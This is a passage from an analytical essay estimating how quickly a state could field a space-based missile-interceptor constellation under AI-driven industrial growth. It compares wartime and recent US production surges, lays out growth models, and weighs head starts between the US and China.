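| Long checks in orbit | Analysis and software fixes | Changing orbit, calibration, waiting for targets |

Much of the agency's delay has come from software and coordination, which AI could speed up, so treating testing as a purely physical bottleneck is too pessimistic. With very capable AI, an interceptor programme might need four months for qualification, a year for flight tests and ten weeks for checkout in orbit, and some of these stages could overlap. Getting the total much below a year would be hard without launching interceptors that the state had barely tested.

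### Flying early and fixing the next batch

Launching barely tested satellites can be sensible. If satellites are cheap and launches are frequent, a company may learn more from ten imperfect satellites in orbit than from another year of ground tests. SpaceX launched its first 60 Starlink satellites only 15 months after its first two test satellites. The Space Development Agency also plans to improve its satellites with each tranche and can tolerate losing a few.

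Traditional standards give little guidance on how far to take this. ECSS (2022), the European test standard for spacecraft, does not cover constellations. *Thermal Test Tailoring Guidelines for Class C and D Space Programs* (Welch, 2021) describes the American practice of sorting missions into four classes by how much risk they can bear. A Class A satellite is critical to the nation and may take four or more years to develop. A Class D satellite can take as little as one year, and its contract may have no formal requirements beyond critical safety checks and other technical requirements. An interceptor constellation belongs in Class A because of its importance, but each interceptor is replaceable, like a Class D satellite.

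A state with abundant factories could accept less reliable interceptors and fire more of them at each missile. If each one is 90 percent reliable, firing two gives a 99 percent chance that at least one works. After only five successful flights, a cautious planner could assume no more than 63 percent reliability and would have to fire five for the same chance, which would require a constellation two and a half times as large. In an industrial explosion, the additional interceptors might arrive sooner than the results of 17 more flight tests.

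That calculation works only if the interceptors fail independently, but copies of one design often fail for the same reason. If an enemy's new decoy fools the sensor, it will fool all five. The more uniform the factory's output, the more likely a fault in one interceptor is to be in all of them. Two designs from different teams would reduce this risk, but the state would have to qualify and flight-test both.

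Fast production also increases the number of faulty units a state builds before it notices a problem:

units with the fault = production rate × time taken to find it

If a fault took five months to appear, the agency would have built about 33 faulty satellites at its recent rate of 78 a year. A factory making 3,900 interceptors a year would have built 1,625 faulty ones. Engineers could correct a software fault by radio, but a bad motor or sensor would stay in orbit until the spacecraft was due for replacement.

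One of the agency's contractors told GAO that the two-year cycle already leads it to use "band-aid" solutions, such as a software workaround in one tranche and a proper hardware repair in the next. That is often good enough for a relay satellite, since users will notice if messages stop arriving, but an interceptor can pass every check for years and still fail the first time anyone fires it.

A state could find such hidden faults by firing a few interceptors from orbit at its own targets. Firing 22 a year would use up less than 0.3 percent of a constellation of 7,800 annually, and the results would apply to interceptors that had actually aged in space. The state would not need to finish these trials before launching the rest.

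Whether to deploy early depends on what the weapon is for. An enemy who does not know how well the interceptors work may hesitate even if half of them would fail. But a government that trusted its interceptors after five successful flights, and so took greater risks in a crisis, could make a disastrous mistake.

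## Checking the estimate against past production surges, their funding and their government powers

Governments have rushed weapons into production before, without AI or robots. Their records are a useful check on the speeds calculated so far.

| Surge | Output at the start | Output reached | Time taken | Money | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 921 in 1939 | 96,318 in 1944 | 5 years | Almost $45 billion from mid-1940 | Aircraft makers and a huge car industry |
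| Liberty cargo ships | None | About 1,200 in 1943 | Under 3 years | About $2 million a ship | A British design with an old type of engine |
| Minuteman nuclear missile | None | About 300 a year | 7 years to deploy 800 | Several billion dollars | Earlier long-range missiles, research on large solid motors |
| 155mm artillery shells | 14,000 a month in 2022 | 36,000 a month in March 2026 | 4 years | Part of $5.3 billion for several munitions | Working plants and a proven shell |
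| PAC-3 interceptors, which Patriot batteries fire from the ground | Under 390 in 2023 | 620 in 2025 | 2 years | $755 million in emergency funds | A factory expansion begun in 2019 |

American aircraft output doubled about every nine months for five years, based on figures in Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. That is faster than the one-year doubling that Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect from an automated economy, although the aircraft industry could draw on the rest of the economy. Output of shells and PAC-3 interceptors has recently doubled about every three years.

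Making 3,900 interceptors a year would require between five and six doublings of the Space Development Agency's recent output. That would take about four years at the aircraft industry's pace and 17 years at the PAC-3's. These aren't forecasts, because an industry that starts from almost nothing can double quickly at first. People did the work in both cases, so something other than AI must explain the difference in pace.

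### Aircraft and Willow Run

Before the Second World War, an order for fifty aircraft was large, and skilled mechanics assembled each one from the floor up. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history, describes the change to moving assembly lines. Between 1940 and 1944, output rose 45-fold by weight. Floor space grew perhaps 12-fold and the workforce about 16-fold, so output per worker rose a little less than threefold. The official history mainly credits new production methods. By its own figures, the larger workforce contributed more than the rise in output per worker, but the new methods made it possible to use the extra workers, most of whom had never built an aircraft.

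The main shortage changed as the surge went on. Until the end of 1942 it was often machine tools. One plant in Omaha had half its tools on the day they were all due. Aluminium was short until the summer of 1943. Managers were scarce too, since the five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees to more than 100,000 in five years. Officials began to worry seriously about labour only in late 1943, and the labour shortage turned out milder than they had feared.

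Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft like cars. Ford broke ground in 1941 to make the B-24, a bomber that another company had already designed. It had trouble adapting car-making methods, started production later than most other manufacturers and reached high output only in 1944. At its peak it finished a bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. It made 5,476 in 1944 and the first half of 1945, or about 3,700 a year. A state would need to build 3,900 interceptors a year to have 7,800 in two years. A single factory with 1940s technology came close to that rate, but took about three years to reach it.

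Manufacturers wanted the government to freeze its designs, but the air force could not fully agree because crews in the desert and the Arctic needed different equipment. As a compromise, factories built a standard model and sent finished aircraft to separate modification centres. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak, and two depots in Europe had another 28,000, most of whom did the same work.

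An interceptor programme could copy this by refitting finished units between the factory and the launch pad. The production line would keep running while engineers replaced a sensor that a new decoy could fool. After launch, they could change only the software. They would also have to test each refitted version, and this takes longer for a spacecraft than for an aircraft, which a pilot can test-fly and land.

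The air force accepted some defects as well. It rushed the B-29 bomber into service and did much of the testing in combat. It also pushed so hard for complete aircraft that it neglected spare parts, and by the summer of 1941 it was using about a fifth of newly delivered aircraft for parts. A government that judged its missile shield by the number of interceptors in orbit could similarly neglect ground stations or relay satellites.

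### Liberty ships and the learning curve

In January 1943, a B-17 bomber took Boeing's Seattle plant and its subcontractors 35,400 hours of labour. A year later it took 18,600. The learning curve expresses such savings as a formula:

hours for unit n = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

On an "80 percent curve", each doubling of total production cuts the hours per unit by 20 percent, which makes *b* about 0.32. If the first interceptor took 10,000 hours, the 100th would take about 2,300, the 1,000th about 1,100 and the 7,800th about 560. More than three-quarters of the possible saving comes within the first hundred units.

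The formula describes how hours fall, but experience is not necessarily the cause. Boeing cut its hours by 47 percent that year. On an 80 percent curve, that would have required multiplying its total B-17 production more than sevenfold. Boeing had already built more than a thousand by January 1943, so its total would have had to pass 7,000, which is about as many as it built in the entire war. Either Boeing learned unusually fast or something besides experience helped.

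Economists have studied this problem most closely in the Liberty ships, the simple cargo ships that American yards built from 1941. The first took eight months from laying the keel to delivery, and the average later fell to about six weeks. For decades this was a textbook example of learning by doing. Peter Thompson went back to the wartime records in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) and attributed part of the apparent learning to the equipment the yards kept adding and to a decline in the ships' quality. Many hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

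Experience seems to explain only about half of the fall in costs across American war production more generally. The other half came with time, regardless of how many units a factory had built.

Suppose half of the learning curve's slope came from added equipment, so that *b* for experience alone is 0.16. The 1,000th interceptor would then take 3,300 hours instead of 1,100 unless the state also bought the equipment. A forecaster who counts the gain from new robots and then applies the full historical curve counts some of that gain twice.

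AI could speed up the part of a production surge that comes from learning through experience. In 1942, aircraft companies had to hire 2,100 people to expand their workforce by 1,000, because so many workers left, taking much of their experience with them. Robots would avoid this turnover, and their owner could copy an improved method, such as a better way to route a cable, to all of them overnight.

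### Minuteman

Of these weapons, the Minuteman missile is most like an interceptor. It uses solid fuel, needs precise guidance, and must be able to fire at short notice after waiting for years. The Pentagon approved it in February 1958, and the first missiles went on alert 56 months later, in late October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. By the middle of 1965, 32 months after that, the Air Force had deployed 800.

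The wait for the first missile was therefore close to the five years that the baseline allows for the first interceptors. This is evidence against blaming long schedules mainly on modern bureaucracy, because Minuteman had high priority and plenty of money. The Air Force also overlapped development with production, dug silos while it was still testing, and deployed the first model even though it fell well short of its planned range.

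Minuteman's later production rate of about 300 missiles a year is less encouraging, because CBO's constellation would need five times as many interceptors a year just for replacements. The interceptors should be easier to make in large numbers, since they would be much smaller than Minuteman missiles and would not need silos. But the baseline assumes that a new production line could make 1,560 a year as soon as the first interceptors were ready, and no American programme for a comparably complex missile has started that fast.

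### Shells and interceptors since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to raise its production of 155mm shells from 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general found that production had reached only 36,000 a month by March 2026 (Breaking Defense, *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*, 2026).

The largest single failure was a new plant in Mesquite, Texas. It cost the Army $469 million and was supposed to make metal bodies for 30,000 shells a month, but had not made any that met the specifications. The Army had promoted the plant as highly automated, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). To save time, the contractor adapted equipment designed for an older shell, though nobody had shown that it could make the new one. Better AI might have spotted the mismatch sooner, but the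 Army already knew the process was unproven and accepted the risk.

Mesquite accounts for less than half of the shortfall. The Scranton plant was making 15,000 shell bodies a month instead of 35,000 because of trouble with equipment upgrades. New production can go badly wrong even where output matters less than it does for artillery shells. *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that the contractor had delivered 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026.

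Efforts to increase guided missile production have had mixed results. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four missiles to explain why production of some surged and others did not. The Army had been buying PAC-3 interceptors steadily, and the manufacturer began expanding its factory in 2019. PAC-3 production doubled between 2022 and 2024. Production of the Javelin anti-tank missile, whose line had been barely active, rose by 14 percent.

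The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, did worst. The United States had not bought one for 18 years. The Pentagon placed an order within weeks of receiving the money in May 2022, but expected no deliveries until at least mid-2026. Suppliers no longer made some parts of the seeker, the device that guides the missile to its target, so engineers had to redesign it. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired.

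Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis mattered more than money spent during it. Four missiles are a small sample, and the Army may have kept buying the PAC-3 partly because its programme was already well run. But the Stinger's experience is still a strong warning for a programme that has no production line.

The next targets are higher. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* lists plans to raise capacity from about 600 PAC-3s a year to 2,000 by 2030. Capacity for THAAD, a larger interceptor for ballistic missiles, would rise from 96 a year to 400. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin announce plans to triple PAC-3 production* (2026), the missile-defence expert Tom Karako says the PAC-3 figure probably reflects "the limits of the possible". A programme for 3,900 space-based interceptors a year would have to build almost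 ten times the THAAD target and also put the interceptors in orbit.

Production of cheaper weapons may grow much faster. CSIS reports that Anduril signed an agreement in May 2026 to supply a new low-cost cruise missile and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. The Tomahawk, an older cruise missile, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. Anduril's schedule is still unproven, but it supports the idea that engineers should design an interceptor for easy production from the start, even if that somewhat reduces its performance.

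### Orders, money and materials

During the Second World War, the US government would buy almost every aircraft that industry could make. The aircraft industry's output in 1944 was worth $16.7 billion, more than 7 percent of US economic output, and military spending as a whole took about two-fifths of US output. The $190 billion a year estimated earlier for 3,900 interceptors is about 0.6 percent of today's US economy. The government could afford that without anything like wartime mobilisation, but it would have to commit the money for years.

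American munitions budgets have been much less steady. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions* gives the Air Force's missile budget as $6.0 billion in 2024, $3.7 billion in 2026 and a planned $11.4 billion in 2027.

To help fix this, Congress allowed the Pentagon to sign contracts running through fiscal 2032 for eight kinds of missile, according to Defense One (2026). But that permission doesn't include the money to pay for them. CSIS found that 92 percent of the PAC-3s in the 2027 request depended on a separate one-off bill that Congress might not pass.

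In November 2026 the government was also running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds spending at the previous year's level and blocks new projects. Golden Dome's managers said they were unaffected because they had earlier one-off funding that they could spend over several years, which DefenseScoop puts at nearly $25 billion. That is a good argument for multi-year funding, but it also shows how much the programme depends on Congress granting such one-off funding again.

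The two eras also differ in who pays for factories. During the Second World War the government financed most new aircraft plants, so a company did not face ruin if orders stopped. The Pentagon now expects contractors to invest first, which protects taxpayers from another Mesquite. EurAsian Times (2026) reports that the Pentagon's acting comptroller said "We're making them put skin in the game" and that companies face penalties if they miss agreed production rates. Lockheed Martin has committed more than $9 billion and says it began investing in PAC-3 production more than a year before it received a contract.

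That is easier to do for a missile that many countries want to buy. A space-based interceptor would have one customer, whose programme chief has said he may not buy it. In *Golden Dome’s Rapid Timeline Collides With Industry Funding Fears*, Machi describes the tension between the White House's deadlines and companies' worries about money. Automation would not remove this problem, because the owners of a robot factory would also want to know who will pay for its output.

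The production surge of the 1940s needed government powers as well as money. The government stopped car production, which gave parts makers little choice but to take military work. It pooled common machine tools, and from 1943 its Controlled Materials Plan divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminium between programmes. When aluminium ran short again in early 1945, the army released 1,000 soldiers to work in a Tennessee plant.

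Today's nearest equivalent is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to fill government orders ahead of others. Its Title III funds new production capacity. The White House used Title III for Ukraine in October 2022, and Loidolt wants Congress to renew and fund the act. Putting interceptors first would shorten their wait for chips or transformers, but it would not create a second supplier for a part that only one firm can make.

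The act also works best when the government knows what it needs. GAO found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). AI could help draw up such a plan, but the services would still have to agree on whose weapons take priority.

Full funding would not quickly make up for lost time either. JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026) estimates that rebuilding stocks of four important missiles to the level US strategy requires would take 3.5 to 6 years even if Congress paid for all of them. JINSA is a think tank that favours a stronger military, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its estimate is consistent with the manufacturing times of 25 to 51 months that CSIS gives for such weapons.

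### What automated labour would change

Robots would have helped the wartime factories less than the size of the factories' workforce suggests. For the first three years, shortages of tools, metal and managers held back production more than a shortage of workers did. If a million robots had arrived in 1941, many would have stood idle waiting for tools, as human workers did. AI might have helped more with management, because companies were short of people who could run a plant thirty times its old size.

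However, an industrial explosion could speed up a surge in ways besides adding labour. Robots would also make the machine tools and smelt the aluminium, so each of those shortages should end sooner. Because they could switch from making cars to making spacecraft, they would also restore something like the reserve that the car industry provided in 1941. Output in 1944 was also below its physical limit, as the government was already cutting aluminium production that year because it feared a surplus.

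Modern weapons make it harder to convert civilian factories. A car company in 1942 could learn to make wings and engines from aluminium and steel, but few civilian factories today could make an infrared detector or a seeker, even with unlimited labour. Loidolt cites a study of 35 important munitions in which 98 percent of the critical components from lower-tier suppliers came from a single source. The wartime aircraft industry had an estimated 162,000 subcontractors. Robots could build more plants for such parts, but engineers would have to qualify each plant's output, and even redesigning an old part can take a long time, as it did with the Stinger's seeker.

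These differences affect how much the past record should count against a forecast of unprecedented growth. For yearly output, it should count for little once robots can build factories, because an industry run by people has already doubled its output in less than a year. The record matters more before then, since the United States, with ordinary budgets and existing suppliers, has recently needed about three years to double its output of weapons it already knew how to make.

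History deserves much more weight in estimating the time to the first working unit. Minuteman took 56 months even with an urgent need and generous funding, and part of that time went on test flights and corrections that extra labour could not have shortened much. A forecaster who predicts the first interceptor in two years should be able to identify which 32 months AI would remove. Faster design and coding could save many of them, but better factories could not save most.

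The weight also depends on how likely full automation is to arrive in time. Suppose a forecaster gives it a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2028. In the other three cases, production would still depend on human workers and today's suppliers. The records since 2022 would then be a better guide than any calculated growth rate, unless the government mobilised industry as it did in 1942.

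## Adding up the schedule and comparing it with a rival's

The total schedule is the time to the first qualified interceptor plus the time to build the rest. The example below is illustrative because nobody has put such a weapon into service. Suppose a state wants 2,000 interceptors, about as many as Todd Harrison calculated would be needed to stop a single missile. Its factory starts by building 100 a year, a little faster than the Space Development Agency has recently launched satellites, and each interceptor lasts five years.

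### Building the 2,000

If output starts at *r* a year and grows at a continuous rate *g*, the factory reaches a total of N interceptors after *t* years:

t = ln(1 + g × N ÷ r) ÷ g

After five years the oldest interceptors begin to wear out, so only the last five years' production is still in orbit:

interceptors in orbit = (r ÷ g) × exp(g × t) × (1 − exp(−5 × g))

| Growth rate per year | Output doubles every | Years until 2,000 are in orbit |
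|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never (the constellation stops at 500) |
| 0.20 | 3.5 years | 9.2 |
| 0.32 | 2.2 years | 6.5 |
| 0.59 | 1.2 years | 4.3 |
| 1.28 | 6.5 months | 2.6 |

A rate of 0.20 is slightly slower than the recent growth in artillery shells and PAC-3 interceptors. The next two rates are Binder's for an automated economy, with and without consumption. The fastest rate is from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, where Binder adds several of the faster methods described earlier. He is most confident about dropping offices and other things that only human workers need. With that change alone, his growth rate is 0.88, and the 2,000 interceptors would take 3.3 years.

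Raising the growth rate from 0.59 to 1.28 more than doubles it but saves only 1.7 years. In either case, the factory builds most of the interceptors late. At 0.59, it takes more than three years to build the first thousand and about one year to build the second. By then it is making almost 1,300 a year, enough to fill about 75 Falcon 9 rockets if each interceptor weighs a tonne.

Robots might multiply faster than any of these rates. Forethought points out that investors would put outside money into such profitable machines, so their number could double within months. Interceptor production could not grow that fast for long unless the supply of the scarcest part did too.

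### The whole schedule in three cases

Tranche 1 will have taken about 60 months from contract to regular service, 43 of them before the first launch. If design and software took 21 of those 43 months, as in the earlier example, then parts, assembly and ground tests took the other 22. The table applies the same breakdown to an interceptor, assuming the state starts building its factory on the first day.

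| | Tranche 1's pace | AI in offices only | AI directs workers | Automated factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software (months) | 21 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Parts, assembly and ground tests (months) | 22 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Flight tests and checks in orbit (months) | 17 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Time to first interceptor (years) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Time to build 2,000 (years) | 9.2 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
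| Total (years) | 14.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |

In all three AI cases, design and software go five times faster, which is more than current AI seems able to deliver. With AI only in offices, the programme still faces the usual queues for parts, though it saves a few months by diagnosing faults sooner. Automated factories remove most queues, leaving about six months to make and assemble the parts and four months for qualification tests. Flight tests still take about a year.

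Forethought expects the gain from AI-directed work to arrive within a few years. In the table, output is assumed to rise 4.5-fold over three years, as in the earlier satellite-factory example, and then to grow at a rate of 0.20.

Full automation would save 34 months on the first interceptor. AI in offices accounts for 21 of those months, but it does almost nothing to speed up the other 1,999 interceptors. So a forecaster who hears only that AI has halved the time to a first prototype could badly misjudge when the constellation will be complete.

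The automated case also assumes that capable robots exist from the first day. If they arrived while engineers were still testing the first interceptor, the state would take 3.3 years to reach the build, as in the offices-only case, and another 4.3 years to finish the automated build, for a total of 7.6 years. If they arrived much later, production would be slow for most of the build.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy in which this second possibility lasts for generations. In its numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92. The gap is this long because the paper assumes that physical work needs far more computing power, so the example illustrates a long gap but is not evidence that one is likely. If capable AI could also run robots, as Binder argues, the gap would probably be much shorter.

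### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the automated case, which takes 6.5 years, and halves or doubles one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Total if halved (years) | Total if doubled (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0.59 a year | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| Time to first interceptor | 26 months | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Starting output | 100 a year | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Number needed | 2,000 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
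| Interceptor life | 5 years | 6.8 | 6.5 |

The growth rate affects the total most and is also the least certain input. Raising it from 0.20 to 1.28 cuts the total from 11.4 years to 4.7. When growth is very fast, though, the time to the first interceptor makes up most of the wait, so doubling the growth rate from 1.28 would save only one more year.

Growth also makes the size of the constellation less important. At a growth rate of 0.59, CBO's 7,800 interceptors would take 6.6 years to build, only 2.3 years longer than 2,000 would take. The life of each interceptor hardly matters at that rate, because most of the constellation is new. But at 0.20, the build would take almost 11 years instead of nine if the interceptors lasted three years instead of five.

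A government has much more control over starting output than over growth, though starting output looks less important in the table. If the state paid for a factory that made 1,000 interceptors a year from the start, it would have 2,000 after two years with no growth. Adding the offices-only time to the first interceptor gives a total of 5.3 years, faster than the automated case. But a government that built such a plant before the first flight tests would risk another Mesquite. If output started at Minuteman's rate of 300 a year, with growth of 0.20, the offices-only total would be about 7.5 years.

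### Signs that would change the estimate

Several of these inputs will become easier to judge over the next few years.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | What would shorten the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First launch of Tranche 2 | Due by September 2027 | A launch on time, followed by checks that take four months or less |
| Waits for scarce parts | 130 weeks or more for some electrical equipment, up to 10 months for some rocket nozzles | Shorter waits while orders are rising |
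| Interceptor flight tests | First demonstrations planned for 2027 | A test every week or two, even after a failure |
| Robots in factories | About 2,900 humanoids shipped for manufacturing in the first half of the year | Hundreds of thousands a year that work at human speed |
| New automated plants | A robot plant and a shell plant both far below their targets | Full output within a year of opening |
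| Interceptor contracts | Prototypes only | Money for a plant that can make 1,000 a year |

A shorter wait for parts may only mean that customers have cancelled orders, so a forecaster should also check shipments. Longer waits for machine tools could even be an early sign of an industrial explosion, if shipments were also rising fast and the buyers were building robot factories.

Robot numbers would be easier to notice. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the stock of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. If the stock were still in the hundreds of thousands after two years, growth would probably be well below Binder's rates.

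### Turning a head start into a lead

A state that finishes in 6.5 years instead of 14 gains nothing on a rival that speeds up equally and starts on the same day. With growth written as a rate *g* instead of a doubling time, the earlier formula for a head start of L years becomes:

leader's output ÷ follower's output = exp(g × L)

Binder expects a two-year head start to give a fourfold lead, which corresponds to a growth rate of 0.69 a year, with output doubling annually. The same head start gives 3.3 times the rival's output at a growth rate of 0.59, 1.9 times at 0.32, and 13 times at 1.28.

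The formula assumes that the two economies start out the same size. If the rival's industry is twice as large, the leader needs a head start of one doubling time just to match it. Once both are growing, the ratio between the two economies stays constant, so a head start alone does not keep increasing the leader's relative advantage.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers growth that keeps speeding up as an economy gets larger. He illustrates it with this equation, in which *k* is a constant:

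output after t years = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × t)

Under this kind of growth, the country that starts with the largest output eventually produces nearly everything. For example, if one country starts with an output of 1.5, another starts with 1, and *k* is 0.1, then after six years the first produces 15 and the second 2.5. The larger country's output has gone from 1.5 times the smaller's to 6 times.

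Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would first need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, as Britain greatly increased its share during the Industrial Revolution. China might reach it instead, especially if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

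No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. He argues that a leading country might accept such a loss if its economy were about to start doubling every year, or might gradually separate from its trading partners.

Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart, and AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that made its own companies rich. He thinks such restrictions would most likely come from the United States and its allies extending their current controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

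Potential members of such a bloc might also worry that they would later be left behind. If 51 of 100 people can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson does not think this worry would deter a single country, whose government could prevent a breakaway, or a bloc with a strong shared ideology.

Resources in space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would be very hard to overtake. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of those resources, unless the first country to arrive could keep the others out. Interceptors might help it block them, because a weapon that can hit a rising missile may also be able to hit a rising rocket.

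### RAND's model of lasting advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and computing hardware. Rivals' copying and investment tend to close these gaps. But wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use.

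Suppose that the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by 20 percent a year on their own. While hardware is plentiful, they widen instead if:

effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > 0.2 × 0.2

If both effects are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up, but if both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and even a small lead keeps growing. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it can protect the lead if the leader uses its higher income to buy hardware faster than the follower can.

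Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months and settings drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the follower caught up or was on course to do so. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of simulations, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. These extreme cases took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, and 96 percent of them included AI progress that sped itself up. A longer head start widened the final gap but did not make catching up less common.

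These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not probabilities. The setting that decides whether a lead in AI quality reinforces itself ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. Positive values produce an intelligence explosion of some kind, so five-eighths of the simulations assume one from the start. Sytsma also based the top of that range on estimates from a paper that Davidson co-wrote, so the two analyses are not independent. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that both sides can use it reliably. In an appendix that relaxes the first assumption, a lasting advantage is still possible, though probably with different timing.

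The results on timing are more useful to a government that is behind. Sytsma tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader is five times richer. The strongest policy, which restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its hardware expansion, prevented a hundredfold gap in 12 percent of the cases with self-accelerating AI and 93 percent of the cases without it. Acting earlier raised the success rate with self-accelerating AI to about 25 percent. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a head start of 2.7 years produces a fivefold gap, and many weapon programmes spend longer than that on design.

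### How fast rivals can copy

Sytsma also cites the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that one side could gain a decisive advantage even if progress were gradual. He reasoned that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at a human pace and would speed up less than invention. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it did then, a four-year delay would put the side that was copying the equivalent of 40 years behind.

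This argument is persuasive if the follower must rely on human engineers. But if the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, it can examine a captured robot or a published result as quickly as the leader invents the next one, and it starts with more clues. The size of the AI gap during the few months of fastest progress may therefore matter more than the quality of anyone's spies.

A follower that copies a design also needs a factory to build it. Even if it took only a month to learn how to build an interceptor, the follower would still have to find the parts, qualify its own version and run its own flight tests. In the automated case, those steps take 22 of the 26 months before the first interceptor.

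### China's industrial base

China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, and a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Davidson and MacAskill discussed on a Forethought podcast whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

Construction speed is one way that could happen. Denain and Rivière's building times for robot plants imply an average delay of about 0.35 years in China and one year in the West. With those delays and *a* at 0.79, the earlier one-industry formula gives growth rates of 0.63 a year for China and 0.49 for the United States.

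If the United States now gets a two-year head start and China gets twice the industrial base, American output is 1.3 times China's when China begins. China catches up about two years later. These inputs are rough, and robots might learn to build as fast in Ohio as in Shanghai, but the example shows how quickly slow construction can erase a lead in AI.

Binder expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher for another reason. He wrote in a comment under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that China's economy relies more on labour, as America's did in the decades when its methods allowed faster growth, though he could not find reliable Chinese data.

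An authoritarian government might also speed up growth by forcing its people to consume less, but only up to a point. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that, with half-year construction delays, raising the share of output an economy saves from 30 to 50 percent cuts the time to the first doubling of energy from 5.3 years to 4.3. Saving more than about 70 percent brings no further gain, because the industries that make machinery cannot expand any faster. Democracies that saved half their output would therefore grow only slightly slower than a rival that forced its people to save more.

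The United States starts well ahead in space. In November 2026, Forethought released a podcast in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They also ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. The lead could help with interceptors for a while, because they are useless without rockets to launch them. But China could build its own rockets if it had far more factories than the United States.

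### What a rival would see, and what it could do

A rival would notice much of an industrial build-out, because power stations, mines and large factories show up in satellite images and other countries can track every launch. The rival would have more trouble telling what the factories were for, since general-purpose robots can switch from making cars to making interceptors. Design work and software would be almost invisible, as would the interceptors' reliability, which even the state building them might not know very well.

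Counting interceptors in orbit would give a rival late warning. At a growth rate of 0.59, the constellation has only 1,000 of its 2,000 interceptors a year before completion. A rival that waited for proof would have little time to respond, so it might react to the factories instead, even if the state had built them for another purpose.

A rival could respond by building more missiles. CBO's constellation needs 780 interceptors for each missile it is meant to stop. Even if an interceptor cost only a tenth as much as a missile, the defender would have to spend 78 times as much as the attacker. If the two economies were the same size and spent the same share of output, the defender would need a head start of ln(78) ÷ 0.59, or 7.4 years. With a growth rate of 1.28 instead of 0.59, it would still need 3.4 years.

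Better interceptors would lower that ratio, and a rival might be unable to launch its missiles close enough together to overwhelm the defence. But the rival could also attack the system in cheaper ways. Parrack and Davidson list several, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A country about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to try them before the constellation was complete.
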